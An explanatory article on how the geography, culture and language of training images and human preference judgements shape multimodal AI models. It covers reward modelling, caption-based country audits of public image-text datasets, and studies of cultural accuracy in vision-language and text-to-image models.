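# Whose preferences multimodal AI models learn: the geography, culture and language of training images and human judgements

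## What is preference data, and how does it shape a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, here mostly images and text. A vision-language model takes an image and text together as input, for example to answer a question about a photograph. A text-to-image model makes an image from a written prompt. Both learn from image-text datasets, which are large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. They also learn from preference data, which records the output a person chose from several, or how they rated the outputs.

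Some countries, cultures and languages supply far more of the training images and human judgements than others. When a user asks for a picture of breakfast, the breakfast a model draws depends on whose pictures it was trained on and whose judgements its developers used to tune it.

### The two stages of training

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes both stages of training for Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025. For the first stage, pretraining, the developers collected billions of image-text pairs. About 55% of the images were classed as nature, a broad category that included food, cityscapes and interiors. Another 27% were design work such as posters and paintings, 13% showed people, and 5% were synthetic images of written text. Some captions were the titles, tags and descriptions that websites had attached to the images,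 others were written by one of Alibaba's vision-language models, and a third group combined the two. The website captions were noisy, but they contained names, such as those of plants, that machine-written captions often lack.

In pretraining, developers add random noise to an image and train the model to use the noisy version and the caption to predict how to remove the noise. After enough training, the model can generate a picture from pure noise and a new prompt. What it draws for "wedding" or "kitchen" comes largely from the training images captioned with such words.

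The second stage is post-training. The Qwen developers first fine-tuned the model on selected images, which had to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. They then used preference tuning, which trains a model further to produce outputs like those preferred in preference data or scored highly by a reward model. A reward model is trained on preference data to score outputs as people would. For each prompt, the model made several images, and annotators (people who judge outputs, usually for pay) picked the best and the worst. In a last, smaller round, a reward model replaced the annotators.

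Pretraining largely determines what a model can draw, and post-training largely determines which of those things it draws by default. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that thousands of different images can correctly answer one prompt. As fine-tuning continues, a model's outputs converge on the most common patterns in the fine-tuning data, and its images become sharper and more conventional. A request for "a house" has no single right answer, so the people who do the post-training have a large say in which house appears.

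### One preference record

A record for a text-to-image model is a small thing. This one comes from the instructions that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, wrote for their annotators:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A cat with two horns on its head |
| Image A | A cat with elf ears where the horns should be |
| Image B | A blurred cat with badly distorted, repeated parts |
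| Choice | A |

Neither image is good. The instructions rank looks above accuracy, so an image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity should win even if the other matches the prompt better. Annotators were to compare the images with the prompt when both looked about equally attractive. This does little harm with cats, but when a prompt names a particular garment or dish, the same rule favors an attractive picture of the wrong one over a poorly made picture of the right one.

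Other datasets use different formats. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), by Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, describes a web application of the same name in which users wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again. For a vision-language model, the record contains an image with a text prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a paper on multimodal reward models, uses this format for training. A choice alone does not show why the person made it or how strongly they felt. Often the data does not show who made the choice either. Wu and colleagues, for example, did not track which annotator made which choice.

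### From many choices to one score

Reward models for images typically rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the score that the reward model gives to image a for the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

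If a half-trained reward model scores the two cat images at 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. The annotator picked A, so the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. The training step pushes A's score up and B's down a little. If the annotator had picked B, the penalty would have been about 1.31, and the push would have been 2.7 times as strong in the opposite direction. Over many records of this pair, the pushes cancel out once the predicted probability matches the share of annotators who chose A. If 70 out of 100 choose A, the gap settles near ln(70/30), or about 0.85, regardless of who the other 30 are.

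The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value. The formula also assumes that each image has a quality of its own, regardless of the image it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. The scoring function r takes an image and a prompt as inputs, but no information about the person who judged the image.

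Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on 583,747 records from 4,375 Pick-a-Pic users. On new prompts, it scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who served as the human experts, scored 68.0%. The researchers argue that the experts did worse than the model because they did not know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The same problem could affect any dataset in which one person writes the prompt and a stranger judges the images.

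To tune a text-to-image model with a reward model, developers generate a group of images for one prompt and score each with the reward model. They then train the image model towards the images that score above the group's average and away from those below. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones it learned from. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. It scores an output by how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than a frozen earlier copy is. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to favour the chosen outputs over the rejected ones.

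Preference datasets have grown quickly. The reward model in *ImageReward* (2023) learned from 136,892 comparisons. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare images from two models without knowing which model made which. They combined the resulting reward model with automatic checks on whether an image followed its prompt, and used both to tune FLUX.2-dev, an open model. Its rating on Arena's leaderboard rose by 69 points, which on the usual scale means the tuned model would win about 60% of votes against the untuned version.

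The votes affected style as well as quality. When Ban and colleagues tuned the model on the preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even with the automatic checks, an audit of 205 failures found a recurring drift towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow, the untuned model kept to that style, but the tuned one moved towards a photograph. The researchers had to build a detector to stop preferences from overriding the request.

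### Where particular people enter

The people who make and caption images are the first to influence a multimodal model. *Models All the Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp, 2024) shows that in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image-text pairs, captions from many sites were written to attract search engines rather than to describe the image, and AI systems wrote some of the others. Looking at every image for one second would take a person 781 years, so developers filter such collections by machine, and the filters also pass preferences on to the model. One of the most widely used filters, the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, scores images for beauty and helped to select the training data for Stable Diffusion, a well-known text-to-image model. It was trained on human ratings of photographs and generated images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited it in *The Algorithmic Gaze* and object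 that a single measure of beauty cannot represent tastes that vary with person and culture. Annotators therefore influence pretraining too, before anyone compares two outputs of the finished model.

Prompt writers decide what the judgements are about. Pick-a-Pic recruited its users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and they asked for what they wanted to see. Wu and colleagues took many of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of user requests, about 15% of which name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. They used ChatGPT to remove such style words, which reduced a long request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting to one plain sentence about a regal Isis. Ban and colleagues filtered the prompts for tuning their models more strictly. They used a language model to remove prompts that weren't in fluent English or that hinged on "niche" named entities, although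 which festivals, singers or dishes count as niche depends a good deal on where one lives. They reported that training on unfiltered prompts gave worse results.

The people who write the rating rules decide what "better" means. Wu and colleagues asked for "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which leaves each annotator to decide what is universal. The Qwen developers required bright, photorealistic images, which counts against dark, flat or stylised traditions of picture-making.

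Annotators then apply the rules, or their own taste where there are none. Pick-a-Pic's annotators were unpaid enthusiasts, while Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors. The contractors' instructions included a warning that machine translation may have garbled the capitalised names in a prompt, so some contractors were probably judging images against garbled translations of the prompts.

Finally, some people's old ratings still influence models through automatic scorers and AI judges (models that developers ask to rate outputs in place of a person). The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Ovis-Image, another Alibaba model, assembled a pool of images, about 90% of which had passed a set of scorers that included PickScore. The model made a second image for each prompt, several scorers rated both, and the image with the higher combined score became the "preferred"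 one. Choices that Pick-a-Pic's users made in 2023 thus helped shape a model of November 2025, and neither those users nor Ovis-Image's customers had any way of knowing it.

These people may live far from one another and from the place an image shows. For example, a visitor from Munich might photograph a wedding in Lagos and post the picture with a German caption, and an annotator in Manila might later compare two generated images of Nigerian weddings. A dataset can therefore contain many pictures of Nigeria but no pictures or judgements by Nigerians.

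### Country as a stand-in for culture

To measure any of this, researchers usually have to sort images and people into groups, and country is often the most readily available label. Captions mention countries and cities, recruitment platforms record where workers live, and censuses describe national populations. Language is the main alternative. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers on language models, counted 37 that used region as a proxy for culture, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. The survey accepts these proxies as practically useful for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey of work on improving the cultural abilities of language systems, found that language was the main proxy in 72.8% of papers and geography in 22.2%. Among the papers that used geography and compared at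 most ten groups, around half included the United States and India, but 70 of the 79 groups appeared in five papers or fewer.

Using a country or language to stand for a culture hides differences between people. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test of language models for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". National averages hide minorities, and a country label groups a Tamil speaker in Chennai with a Hindi speaker in Delhi. Diasporas are even harder to classify, because a dataset with one column for country must list a woman who grew up in Turkey and lives in Berlin under either Turkey or Germany.

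Better records help with that last problem. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) separately records the country of birth and country of residence of 1,500 people who rated text from language models, along with their ethnicity and religion in their own words. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The recruitment platform could match participants to the census only in the United Kingdom and the United States. For other countries, the country label describes a group of English-speaking crowdworkers who only loosely represent the population.

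Comparisons between countries are still worth making, but they need careful interpretation. If annotators in two countries judge the same images differently, that is evidence about the people recruited in each country. A finding of no difference is harder to interpret, because two national averages can match even when groups within each country disagree sharply.

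## Which countries do public image-text datasets show?

In 2017, well before today's multimodal models existed, *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues) examined which countries the images in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Developers widely used these two public collections to train image classifiers. The researchers worked out an image's country from its web address and surrounding text, which was possible for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. In ImageNet, the US share was around 45%. China supplied about 1% of the images in each collection and India about 2%, although they were then the two most populous countries.

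In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used location data from the photo-sharing site Flickr to map ImageNet, Open Images and a third collection, COCO. The maps showed few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The researchers attributed this partly to builders searching in English. Most builders searched the web for pictures whose tags matched a list of English words, so they missed pictures tagged in other languages.

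The image-text datasets used to train later models are far larger, and their images rarely come with reliable location data. Most of what researchers know about the geography of these datasets therefore comes from the captions.

### How to find a country in a caption

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, February 2026) is the most careful caption audit so far. It covers three datasets with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en (the English part of a cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M). Developers have used such datasets to train models including Stable Diffusion and Qwen-VL. The original datasets date from 2021 to 2023, so the audit describes the web of a few years ago.

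Basu and colleagues chose 20 everyday things that are common in such datasets. Most were rooms, buildings and landscapes, such as kitchens, hotels and beaches, and the rest were cars, roads, jewellery, wedding dresses and flags. They left out broad categories such as food and festivals because these take different forms in different cultures, so the audit does not cover some of the subjects where culture matters most. For each of the 20 words, they sampled from each dataset up to a million image-text pairs whose captions contained it.

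In one of the paper's examples, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first extracts the place name "Vadodara" from the caption "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver". A program then looks the name up in GeoNames, a database of place names and their countries, and retrieves the ten closest matches. The language model uses these matches and the caption to predict the country, India. It is instructed to count American states and cities as the United States, and to give no country when a caption mentions only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean.

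The last step removes images that do not show what the word names, since a caption that mentions a house may belong to a portrait of the people who live there. Three crowdworkers labelled about 600 images for each of the 20 words, and Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on the majority votes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 out of 1.

They also tested the country predictions. Precision is the share of predicted countries that are right, and recall is the share of true countries that the method finds.

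| Test captions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 LAION captions, labelled by hand | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| About 57,000 captions with place names from around the world swapped in | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with low GDP | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On real web captions, about one in eleven predicted countries is wrong. On Wikipedia sentences, which are tidier than web captions, the method does about as well on low-GDP countries as on the others, so missed place names are unlikely to explain why poor countries seldom appear in the results.

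### A few countries dominate

All of the audit's country shares are shares of location-specified captions, meaning captions that name or imply a place that the method can assign to a country. Among these, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for 48.0%. African countries account for 3.8%, although Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and South American countries account for 1.8%, against about 5% of the world's people. The breakdown by dataset, averaged over the 20 words, is as follows:

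| Continent | Re-LAION2B-en | DataComp1B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 33.6% | 36.9% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| South America | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

In each of Re-LAION, DataComp and CC12M, 15 countries supply more than 70% of the captions that specify a location, and 12 of those 15 are the same in all three datasets. Re-LAION and DataComp both draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Google gathered CC12M with its own crawlers. The similarity therefore probably reflects the English-language web more than how any one team collected it. In Spanish captions, South America's share rises to 26.4%.

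Each continent's share varies widely by subject. Europe supplies 60.8% of the placed house captions in Re-LAION, perhaps because of British property listings. North America supplies 68.8% of the valleys, and Asia has the largest share of the jewellery. South America has 4.1% of the flags but only 0.2% of the kitchens. Anyone can draw or photograph a Brazilian flag without going to Brazil, so South America's 1.6% average probably overstates how much of its everyday life the dataset contains.

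A country's number of captions closely follows its total GDP, with a correlation of 0.82 across the datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Re-LAION, the correlation is only 0.26 with population, 0.34 with the number of internet users and 0.22 with GDP per person. These correlations do not show the cause. Large economies have more shops, hotels and estate agents putting captioned pictures online, but they also attract visitors and news coverage.

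Some imbalance is reasonable, since a landlocked country has no beaches to photograph. For eight of their subjects, Basu and colleagues therefore compared each country's share of the captions with its share of an outside statistic, such as households for houses and length of coastline for beaches. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its share of the statistic, and overrepresented if it was more than one and a half times that share. A country with 3% of the world's households would be underrepresented if it had less than 2% of the house captions and overrepresented if it had more than 4.5%.

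In Re-LAION, an average of 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented. The finding that 47.5% of countries had too few house captions for their number of households is fairly convincing. The finding that 56.2% had too few mountain captions is much weaker because it relies on each country's average elevation, so a small highland country would be expected to have as many mountain pictures as a huge country with the same average elevation.

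### Most captions name no place

The method could not assign a country to 55.1% of the captions in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp and 58.0% in CC12M. It failed most often for the insides of homes. In Re-LAION, it could not assign a country to 83.0% of captions for kitchens and 87.9% for toilets, compared with 12.8% for islands and 16.8% for hotels.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the placed captions, but about 57% of all captions are unplaced. The three countries' share of all captions could therefore be anywhere from about 21%, if none of the unplaced captions come from them, to about 78%, if all of them do. It is 48% only if these countries account for the same share of unplaced captions as of placed ones.

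Captions that name no place may not come from the same mix of countries as captions that do. One unplaced caption in the audit reads "$3285 Two bedroom Apartment for rent". The dollar sign is a clue to the country, which the advertiser evidently saw no need to name. The audit understates the US share if Americans writing for other Americans leave out the place more often than other people do, but overstates it if stock-photo companies outside the US write most of the placeless captions.

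Identifying the country from the image instead is not yet reliable. Basu and colleagues tried GeoCLIP, a model that guesses where a photograph was taken, on images whose captions named a place. It chose the same country as the caption-based method for 60% of images of hills, but only 20% of those of kitchens and 10% of those of jewellery. Large commercial models may do better, but running them on whole datasets would be expensive, and there are no reliable labels to check their answers against.

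### More images, but not always more variety

A country can appear often and still appear in only one way. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a collection contains. A model called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content get similar lists. For N images, the similarities between all pairs form a table K, and the score is

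V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/N, which measure how much of the collection each independent pattern accounts for. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and N if no two have anything in common. Four images that form two unrelated pairs of duplicates have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, so their score is 2.

For each subject, Basu and colleagues ranked countries with more than 100 images by the variety of their images and by the number of images, then compared the two rankings. Countries with more images usually had more variety, but there were many exceptions. The average rank correlation was 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp. It was 0.93 for valleys in Re-LAION, 0.25 for apartments, and slightly negative for toilets in DataComp.

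The Re-LAION sample has 715 images of Norwegian roads and 274 of Mexican ones, but the Mexican images score higher for variety, at 14.0 compared with 8.8. The Norwegian images mostly show roads running through mountains and other scenery. The Mexican images include more people and cars, and their captions often concern the police, the state or migrants. Adding another thousand images of Norwegian mountain roads would hardly change Norway's variety score.

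A country with a higher score is not necessarily shown more fairly. Some of Mexico's variety comes from news about crime and migration, which few Mexicans would choose to represent their roads. CLIP also learned from web images, so it may be worse at distinguishing scenes that were rare in its training data. Even so, the dataset's images are much more varied than those Stable Diffusion generates for the same countries.

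### A second audit, and the puzzle of Iceland

In October 2026, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, published a geographic audit of five image-text datasets, as part of a wider study of how such resources are built and documented. Two of the five, DataComp1B and CC12M, also appear in the audit by Basu and colleagues. The US shares, however, are much lower:

| Dataset | Source of the text | Leading country | US share |
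|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp1B | Web pages | United States | 13.55% |
| WIT (English part) | Wikipedia | United States | 14.59% |
| RedCaps | Reddit | United States | 21.18% |
| COYO-700M | Web pages | United States | 16.30% |
| CC12M | Image descriptions on web pages | Iceland (10.24%) | 9.99% |

The matching rules probably explain much of the gap. Nayeem and Rafiei's program searches captions and related text for 3,413 fixed terms, without using a language model. The terms are 3,036 country names, 83 words for nationalities (such as "Japanese") and 294 entries for national capitals and selected other cities. A country gets four points for each of its names in the text, three for a nationality and two for a city. The program picks the country with the most points and discards ties.

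The list has no category for American states, so a caption about a cabin in rural Ohio is not counted, while the method of Basu and colleagues would assign it to the United States. Both methods would count a cabin in Norway. Americans often name a state or town without the country, so a list like this is bound to miss many American places. Nationality words can also produce false matches. For example, a French bulldog photographed in Ohio would count as a reference to France.

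The two audits also count different things. Basu and colleagues looked at 20 subjects, gave each equal weight and removed images that did not show them. Nayeem and Rafiei counted references to countries in captions on any subject, whether or not the image showed the country, so their US shares do not correct the earlier ones from Basu and colleagues. Basu and colleagues checked their predictions against captions labelled by hand, so their figures are the better guide to individual countries.

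The word list may also help explain why Iceland leads in CC12M. It includes country names in several languages, and the German name for Iceland is "Island". The program puts all text into lower case before matching, so an English caption about any island could count as a full-strength reference to Iceland. Nayeem and Rafiei describe a filter for ambiguous city names, but none for country names. They suggest that repeated websites, habits of writing image descriptions or clusters of similar content may be responsible. The German name alone would not explain why Iceland leads only in CC12M, but a recount without the foreign-language names would show how much it adds to Iceland's count. Basu and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom led in the same dataset.

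Some of the smaller numbers deserve little weight. In RedCaps, the figures for Canada, China, Germany and India are each based on two captions, and a few more captions would reorder most of the ranking.

The audits agree well at the level of continents. Europe, North America and Oceania together account for between 60.9% and 76.5% of the country references that Nayeem and Rafiei could assign, and for between 72% and 78% in the data from Basu and colleagues. Nayeem and Rafiei also found that countries with higher GDP tend to have larger shares, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 among countries with at least a million people. A country's share of GDP accounted for 61% of the variation in the logarithm of its share of references, while its share of population accounted for 25%. This pattern appears even though their method misses many American places, so it does not depend on an exact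 count for the United States.

### The photographer's home is missing

Both audits measure the places that captions refer to, which are usually but not always the places the images show. Another caption in the audit by Basu and colleagues, "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary", gives the location of the business, but the kitchen could be anywhere. Captions also rarely reveal where the photographer or uploader lives, so neither audit can show how many pictures of Kenya come from Kenyans.

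Flickr offers a partial view, because some users state their location in their profiles. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the site for the names of 54 African countries and four European ones, and kept images with coordinates. Country names can be unreliable search terms. Only 5.14% of the results with coordinates for "Chad" came from Chad, while 54.63% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

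Naggita and colleagues sampled 2,000 geotagged images from each of eight countries and compared the coordinates with where the photographers said they lived. For every picture by a local, foreigners had taken about 2.7 in Sierra Leone, 3.7 in the Central African Republic and 4.4 in Djibouti. The figure was about 0.7 in Switzerland and about 0.5 in Finland and Cyprus. When the comparison included all the images, foreigners had taken more pictures than locals in Switzerland too, with a figure of about 1.4, but the figure for Sierra Leone rose to about 4.3.

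Profile locations are imperfect evidence, because someone from Freetown who lives in London counts as a foreigner when they photograph a family visit back home. Flickr's users also did not supply most of the images in Re-LAION, so these ratios may not apply to it. But every image in COCO and many in ImageNet came from Flickr, and the differences between African and European countries are large.

Who takes the pictures probably affects what they show. About 90% of the images in both the African and the European samples showed public places, and nearly 80% were outdoors. At that rate, Switzerland's 129,518 located images would include thousands of private scenes. Sierra Leone has a similar population but only 7,303 located images, of which perhaps 700 would show private settings. Naggita and colleagues warn that collections like this are unlikely to capture African people's private daily life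 or the things that local people consider important.

### Has coverage improved?

The broadest evidence on change over time concerns where dataset makers are based. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 and recorded the country where each organisation behind them had its headquarters. It did not cover image datasets. The location of a headquarters also does not show where the content comes from. About 71% of the video data came from YouTube, so a dataset from an American university may contain clips from anywhere.

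The number of countries with at least one dataset maker rose steadily, and the full collection covers 67. The established countries' contributions grew too. Longpre and colleagues measured how evenly contributions were spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and close to 1 when a single country contributes nearly everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. None of the three had changed significantly since 2013, though video had become slightly more evenly spread. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the text, of the hours of speech and of the hours of video.

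No comparable series exists for images. The US shares from 2017 and 2026 come from different datasets and different methods of identifying a country, so the difference between them cannot show progress or decline. Future caption audits may also find fewer clues to location as machine-written captions, which contain fewer names, replace those from websites. Basu and colleagues urge dataset builders to record where images come from when they collect them. A separate field for the photographer's country, where people are willing to give it, would provide information that captions often lack.

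## Do the gaps in image sources show up in what models recognise and draw?

We would expect a model that has seen few pictures of Chad to recognise and draw it badly, and models often do worse on places that public datasets rarely show. But this is only a correlation, and other factors could contribute to it. Some countries are hard to tell apart from their neighbours, developers tune their models after pretraining, and some commercial image generators rewrite users' prompts. To isolate the effect of the training images, researchers have to change the images or the prompt and keep everything else the same.

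### Guessing the country in a photograph

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on Country211, a collection of photographs with GPS coordinates. The test used 100 images from each of 211 countries, so every country counted equally. The coordinates show where each photograph was taken, but not where the photographer lived.

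The models either named the country freely or chose it from a list. In one version of the list, the wrong options were random countries. In another, they were neighbours or countries with a similar culture. Average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the 16 regions was as follows:

| Region | Free answer | Similar options | Random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
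| North America | 41.9 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 57.9 | 77.5 |
| Southern Africa | 20.4 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| All regions | 27.7 | 63.1 | 76.1 |

The models' open-ended answers fit the caption audits' findings for North America and Central Africa, but less well for South Asia and Western Europe. Kadiyala and colleagues conclude that the models favour a few countries rather than the West as a whole. All six models answered "USA", "India" and "Brazil" too often, and they misidentified many photographs from Africa and rural South America as Indian. This inflates the favoured countries' scores, since a model that always answered "India" would get every Indian photograph right.

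When the models had to choose among similar countries, they were most accurate for Southern Africa, and more accurate for Central America than for Western Europe. Much of the gap in the free answers therefore seems to come from models guessing certain countries by default, rather than from an inability to see differences. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the favoured countries are overrepresented in the training data or look more distinctive. They did not examine the training data, so they could not separate the two explanations.

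### Changing the training data

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing power on different amounts of data. The team, at Google DeepMind, collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew a random sample of 10 billion. One model saw each of the 100 billion pairs once, while the other went through the sample ten times.

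The researchers also tested the models on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, labelled with each household's income. After seeing a few labelled examples, the models had to work out where a picture came from. The model trained on more varied data was right 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the other. Scores on standard tests barely changed. In a larger pair of models, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%.

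Because the smaller set was a random sample, both sets should contain about the same mix of countries. The result suggests that training on more distinct pictures helps a model learn about rarely shown places even if their share of the data stays the same. It does not show what would happen if Africa's share doubled. The benefit was mostly limited to identifying locations. In the larger models, accuracy at naming the objects in Dollar Street rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the gap between income groups narrowed from 33.0 to 32.1 points.

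In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a random set of 5 billion English pairs with two sets of the same size chosen by automatic quality filters. The set chosen by CLIP, which can also score how well a caption fits an image, gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets gave worse results than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. Filtering for quality can therefore make a model worse at recognising less familiar places, even when developers never select by country.

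### Do associations in the data carry over?

The strongest direct comparison between a dataset's contents and a model's behaviour concerns gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of about 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

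The researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then had two versions of Stable Diffusion draw up to 100 usable images for each word, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", and calculated the share of women again.

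The share in the data predicted the share in the generated images well. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other, which means that it accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation between words. For CLIP, which does not draw, they measured how much more closely the model associated a word with pictures of women than with pictures of men:

d(c) = (average similarity to women's images − average similarity to men's images) / standard deviation

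Here c is the word. Dividing by the standard deviation of all the similarities puts different words on a common scale. The fits for CLIP had an R² between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures the researchers used for comparison.

This is better evidence than a low score on a country test, because Girrbach and colleagues counted what was in the data. The CLIP models had trained on that same dataset, and the Stable Diffusion models had trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar. But they did not retrain any model on different data, so the link remains a correlation. The way training works and indirect associations between words may explain some of the variation that the fit does not.

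The study did not test whether associations with countries carry over, and its test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. In the dataset itself, people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their overall share would predict, and people it labelled Black about one and a half times as often. These labels are uncertain, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately about race. A similar test for countries would probably also have too few examples for the places of most interest.

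### Realistic pictures with little variety

Basu and colleagues followed their caption audit with an experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.3, a 2022 model they chose because it was trained only on the English part of LAION. They generated 250 images for each of their 20 subjects in each country, using prompts of the form "photo of a house in India". They compared these with real images from the dataset that had short captions, since long captions describe details that these prompts leave out.

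The comparison used precision and recall, which mean something different for images than for country labels. Both, like the Vendi score, compare images as lists of numbers. Precision measures realism, as the share of generated images that lie close to real ones. Recall measures how much of the real variety the model covers, as the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. If a model drew 250 near-copies of one convincing Mexican street, its precision would be close to 1 and its recall close to 0.

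Stable Diffusion had moderate to high precision and near-zero recall. The real images were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, as measured by the Vendi score. For example, the model's Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the real pictures showed many kinds of car. The problem was much less noticeable for American cars.

Recall was near zero across continents, so it does not show that the model treats rarely pictured countries worse than others. Some of the lost variety probably comes from the prompts, because the model often drew a close-up of the named object, while people photograph cars and kitchens in many settings. The Indian cars are better evidence of unequal treatment, although they are an illustration, not a measurement. They also suggest that models don't simply reproduce gaps in their data, because the training set contained varied pictures of Indian cars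 and the model still drew a narrow, shabby selection.

### Newer models and unfamiliar objects

Text-to-image models have improved greatly since 2022, but less so at drawing objects from particular cultures. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and celebrations. For each country, they recruited three people of that nationality who identified with its culture. Some of these annotators may have been judging from abroad, since nationality does not show where they lived.

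The annotators rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to find such an image in their country and how closely it resembled four real pictures. The table also gives each model's rating on Image Arena, a voting site similar to Arena.

| Model | Image Arena rating | Likely in the country | Similar to real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 587 | 2.72 | 2.09 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 1045 | 2.81 | 2.16 |
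| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1028 | 2.99 | 2.40 |

Based on Image Arena ratings, users would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 to version 1.5 about 93% of the time, but version 3.5's average cultural rating was only about a quarter of a point higher. Tuning a model on general preference votes could therefore make it much more popular without making its pictures of Ghanaian food much more accurate.

One of the artefacts is banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. When the prompt contained only the name, the model drew a bank. When Rege and colleagues added "Ghana", it drew a man. It drew a dumpling only after they also added "dumpling", and a Ghanaian annotator thought the result looked generic.

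The researchers attribute such failures to the "long tail" of the training data, the many things that rarely appear in it. This is plausible for banku, but they did not count how often each artefact appeared in the data. In another of their examples, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 was asked for a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, and produced objects that did not look like pottery. This failure is harder to interpret because DALL-E 3 does not draw directly from the user's words, so the fault may have arisen before image generation began.

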